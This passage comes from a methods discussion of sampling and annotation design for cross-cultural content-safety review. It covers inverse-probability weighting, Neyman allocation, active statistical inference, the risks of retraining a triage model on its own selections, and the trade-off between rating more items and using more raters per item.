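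Selection bias also distorts other measurements. If a safety filter makes mistakes on 40% of contested items and 5% of the others, its error rate is 8.8% across this dataset but 13.8% on the reviewed items. Trends become misleading too, because if a better triage model raised precision from 25% to 35%, the share of contested items among those reviewed would rise by ten points even though the content had not changed.

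Collecting more reviews of the same kind wouldn't help, because the project has no information about items that could never enter the sample. Existing datasets have a similar problem. D3, for example, over-represents divisive comments, and nobody can convert its 10.9% into a rate for ordinary comments without knowing each comment's chance of selection.

### Weighting items by their chance of selection

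If every item has a known chance of review greater than zero, the project can correct the bias with inverse-probability weighting. Each reviewed item counts as one divided by its chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten items. The estimated number of contested items is

$$\hat T = \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is contested and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the project would review it. In the example, the top 1,600 items were certain to get a review, so each counts once. An item in the audit had a chance of 400 in 8,400, so it counts as 21. The estimate is therefore 400 + 33 × 21 = 1,093, close to the true 1,090.

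The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the random draw. Any single estimate can still be far off, especially when some weights are large. For example, a reviewed item that had a one-in-1,000 chance of being selected would add 1,000 to the estimated total if it turned out to be contested.

The same weights also correct estimates of the filter's error rate, the share of objections from each quadrant and most other averages. The project must record each item's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because that chance may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

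### Neyman allocation

A project that wants to estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible can divide its reviews more efficiently than a simple random sample does. The rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ items, of which a share $p_h$ is contested, its share of the reviews should be proportional to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no answer within the group. Large groups need more reviews, and so do groups in which the answer varies a lot from item to item.

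The earlier example of a model with 75% recall and a 33% false alarm rate gives two such groups:

| | Items | Contested | Standard deviation | Items × standard deviation | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,758 | 21.8% | 0.413 | 1,551 | 55% |
| Unflagged | 6,242 | 4.4% | 0.204 | 1,274 | 45% |

A flagged item is five times as likely to be contested as an unflagged one, but it should be only about twice as likely to be reviewed. The unflagged group is large, so even a small error in its estimated rate noticeably changes the total.

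The next table compares ways of dividing 2,000 reviews, with items drawn at random within each group.

| Flagged items reviewed | Unflagged items reviewed | Contested items found | Margin of error for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 435 | No estimate |
| 1,600 | 400 | 366 | ±1.5 points |
| 1,098 (Neyman) | 902 | 278 | ±1.2 points |
| 752 | 1,248 | 218 | ±1.3 points |

The last row matches the groups' shares of the dataset. For the same precision, the Neyman split needs about 18% fewer reviews than a simple random sample. Near that split, shifting reviews to flagged items changes precision slowly but quickly raises the number of contested items found. Reviewing 1,600 flagged items instead of 1,098 finds 88 more contested ones and adds only about 0.2 points to the margin of error. A team that wants both precise estimates and more contested items should therefore review more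 flagged items than Neyman's rule assigns.

The rule requires the contested rates in advance. The project doesn't have them, but it can guess them from a small pilot. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided each group gets some reviews and the weights reflect how the project split the reviews.

### Active statistical inference

Sorting items into two groups discards most of the information in the model's scores. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item its own chance of review and use the model's predictions for the items that nobody reviews. Their estimate of the average label is

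$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left( f(X_i) + \bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)} \right)$$

Here $f(X_i)$ is the model's prediction for item $i$, $Y_i$ is the answer people would give, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the project reviews the item and 0 if not. Every item contributes its prediction, and every reviewed item also contributes a weighted correction for the model's error.

A contested item with a prediction of 0.3 and a one-in-ten chance of review contributes 0.3 to the estimate if it is not reviewed, and 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3 if it is. The average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, the correct value for a contested item. The same calculation for an uncontested item gives 0, which is also correct. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the model is poor, although a poor model makes it noisier.

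Zrnic and Candès show that the most precise estimate comes from making each item's chance of review proportional to the expected size of the model's error. If the prediction is an accurate probability $p$, that size is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as in Neyman's rule. An item with a 33% chance of being contested should then be about twice as likely to be reviewed as one with a 5% chance. An item with a 95% chance should be no more likely to be reviewed than one with a 5% chance, because its answer is equally predictable, whereas a project trying to find contested items would review the 95% item first.

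This rule fails when the model is confidently wrong, because the items with the largest errors are then least likely to be reviewed. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix it with uniform random selection. With a budget of 2,000 reviews for 10,000 items and an even mix, every item has at least a 10% chance of review, and no reviewed item counts as more than ten items.

One test of the method used a survey that asked Americans whether they approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. The method needed over 85% fewer answers about Biden than an ordinary random sample of the same precision, and over 70% fewer about Trump. Most of that saving came from using predictions. Choosing whom to ask saved about 25% compared with a random sample that used the same predictions. In an analysis of income and age in census data, choosing whom to ask saved over 60%.

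Those predictions came from models trained on half the available data, and a triage model is likely to be much weaker. In the example with two groups, whether an item is flagged explains only about 7% of the variance in whether it is contested.

Combining model labels with a few human ones has become an active field in 2026. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use the model's most likely answer as the prediction. A triage model used this way would predict "uncontested" for almost everything, because contested items are rare. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether it helps to keep the model's probabilities instead. They had three language models label three collections of text, including 2,974 online comments from MHS, and corrected the results with a limited number of human labels. On MHS, they used 300 labelled comments to estimate how the rate of hate speech differs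 between platforms.

Keeping the probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and collection. The reduction was 3.4% to 20.8% with a correction like the one above, and 0.6% to 4.1% when another model, trained on the human labels, first adjusted the predictions. On MHS, however, the simple correction did worse than the human labels alone with two of the three language models, even with probabilities. With the adjustment, all three did better than the human labels alone. A project should therefore check that its model's predictions reduce the error before relying on them.

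Active inference makes an item's chance of review directly proportional to the model's uncertainty score, so it can be fragile when those scores are noisy. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes a method that instead learns a smooth curve for converting uncertainty into a chance of review, choosing the curve that makes the final estimate most precise. In a test on chest X-rays that compared how common an enlarged heart is above and below the age of 40, OPAL's estimates were about as precise as those from a random sample with nearly three times as many labels.

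OPAL can also target a comparison between two groups, which changes where the reviews should go. Suppose 80% of a project's items are in English and 20% in Swahili, with similar contested rates and similar model errors. Ma and Candès's formula for comparing odds implies that each Swahili item should have four times an English item's chance of review, so that half of all reviews go to Swahili. Selecting by score alone could leave Swahili with too few reviews for any comparison. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to U-statistics, a class of estimates that includes averages over pairs of items. AUC is also based on comparisons between pairs.

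### Retraining on the model's own selections

If a project retrains its triage model only on reviewed items that the old model selected, the old model's blind spots can carry over to the new one.

Suppose a dataset contains 200 contested insults about religion and 200 contested remarks about caste. The first model's training data had many such insults but no such remarks, so the 2,000 items it ranks highest for review include 160 of the insults but only 10 of the remarks. If the project then trains a new model and counts every unreviewed item as uncontested, 190 of the 200 caste remarks will be marked wrongly in the training data, and the new model will learn to rank them even lower. Leaving out the unreviewed items avoids this error, but the new model still gets 16 times as many examples of contested religious insults as of contested caste remarks.

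The project team could easily mistake this for progress, because the precision of the model's top-scoring items rises as it gets better at recognizing insults about religion. Testing the model on reviewed items wouldn't reveal the missing caste remarks either, because those items would include hardly any.

The risk is greatest for cultures absent from the first round of rating. A model trained on CREHate, which nobody from Quadrant III rated, would have no examples of what only people from that quadrant find unsafe. Reviewing more items won't add any if the reviewers come from the same countries as before.

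Random audits weaken the loop. Auditing one in 20 of the unreviewed items would find about ten of the 190 missing caste remarks, doubling the number of examples. Giving each of those ten a weight of 20 during training would roughly restore the true share of caste remarks, but a model that depends so heavily on ten examples would be unstable. The project should also keep a separate random sample only for testing.

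Retraining can be very useful when the project controls selection in this way. In one experiment, Zrnic and Candès started with a model trained on only ten survey responses. Without updates to the model, active selection did worse than random sampling. When they updated the model after every 100 new responses, active selection needed 30% to 35% fewer responses than random sampling. Their estimates remain valid because the model and the chance of selection at each step depend only on earlier data. They also occasionally use leftover labeling budget regardless of the model's uncertainty, because an overconfident model would otherwise lead them to collect too few labels. The experiment measured the precision of an average, and nobody appears to have measured how retraining affects blind spots in cross-cultural safety review.

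Active learning has the same weakness, and some practitioners are aware of it. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Sampling bias was mentioned by 18% of those who explained why they hadn't used active learning, and by 15% of those who explained why it had worked less well than it could have. More people mentioned practical obstacles, such as a lack of expertise or suitable tools.

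These percentages may understate the problem, because a team can't tell what its selection missed without something to compare it with. Of 33 recent projects in the survey, 39% stopped labelling when the budget ran out, and 30% stopped after testing the model on a separate set of trusted labels. The survey is small and most respondents were academics, many of them in Europe, so it gives only a rough picture of common practice.

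### More items or more raters per item

A fixed number of ratings can cover many items thinly or a few items thoroughly. Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about which is better, largely because they measured different things.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study how to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers using labels that are sometimes wrong. They prove that it's best to collect one label for each of many items instead of taking a majority vote on each of fewer items.

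When the number of labels is fixed, labeling more items once can be a better way to compare two classifiers than labeling fewer items three times. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time, and the better classifier is right on 60% of the items where the two classifiers disagree. With one label on each of 300 of these items, the project picks the better classifier about 98% of the time. With three labels on each of 100 items, decided by majority vote, it does so about 95% of the time. The majority vote is more accurate than a single label, but not by enough to make up for having a third as many items.

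*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern in human evaluations that rank translation systems. One rating for each document gave more stable results than two ratings for half as many documents.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), however, found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer on more items. They simulated comparisons between two AI models, allowing for variation in people's answers to the same item. A related study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten per item. Measures that reflect the full spread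 of answers benefited most from extra raters.

These simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, but the same person usually rates many items. If the same $K$ people rate all $N$ items, the variance of the average rating is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{KN}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance in how harsh people are, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance in how severe items are, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the remaining variance. Adding items does nothing to reduce the first term. A panel that happens to be harsh will be harsh on every item.

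Pandita, Welty and colleagues (May 2026) included this effect in a new simulation in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings to create two imaginary models, one that answers as people do and one with 30% of its answers randomly changed. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could distinguish the two models, and for the most effective number of ratings per item at that total. They did this both for accuracy, which compares each item's most common answer, and for a measure that compares the full spread of answers.

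| Dataset | Does the simulation track raters across items? | Accuracy | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | No | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| DICES-350 | Yes | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| D3 | No | 10,000 ratings, 100 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity comments | No | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 9 per item |
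| Toxicity comments | Yes, in batches | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

For the spread of answers on DICES-350, tracking raters raised the best number of answers per item from 40 to 100. These figures are approximate because the simulation tried only a few values above ten and none above 100. When the simulated models differed by 20% of answers instead of 30%, the best number rose from 80 to 100.

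A thousand ratings at 100 per item cover only ten conversations. Ten were enough to detect the difference in the simulation because the changes were scattered at random over all items. A sample that small would probably miss the failures of a real model that fails only on an uncommon kind of content. The toxicity results also show that one rating per item can be best when only the most common answer matters.

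The right balance therefore depends on the project's goal:

| Goal | Better use of a fixed number of ratings |
|---|---|
| Find which of two filters more often matches a single correct label | One rating on each of many items |
| Find which of two models better matches the spread of people's answers | Often dozens of raters on fewer items |
| Decide whether a particular item divides cultures | Several raters from every group on that item |
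| Estimate how many items divide cultures | A random sample of items, with enough raters per group to settle most of them |

The last goal applies to the audit sample. One rating per item can't show that two groups disagree, and even three per group can bias the estimate of how many contested items fall outside the top scores. If 10% of people in each group would object to a typical uncontested item, about 4% of uncontested items would be wrongly counted as contested. The 8,400 items outside the top scores include 7,710 uncontested ones, so these false alarms would add about 310 to an estimate that should be 690. Auditing more items wouldn't remove this error.

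With 2,400 ratings, the project could audit 400 items with three raters from each of two groups, or 80 items with 15 raters from each. The first plan has a margin of error of about 230 but probably overestimates the total by about 300. The second has almost none of this bias, but its margin of error is about 500. Sequential rating would be better than either.

The project can report a range to allow for unresolved items, which may or may not be contested. If the audit found 33 contested items and ten unresolved ones, the estimate for the 8,400 items would run from about 690 to about 900, before adding the margin for sampling. Nakamura and colleagues propose similar bounds, treating disagreement among language models as a sign that a text remains ambiguous. They recommend that people code a small random sample to find common ambiguities before using the models' disagreements to choose further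 texts for review. Their bounds could be too narrow for cultural disputes, because the models may all give the same label to an item that divides people.
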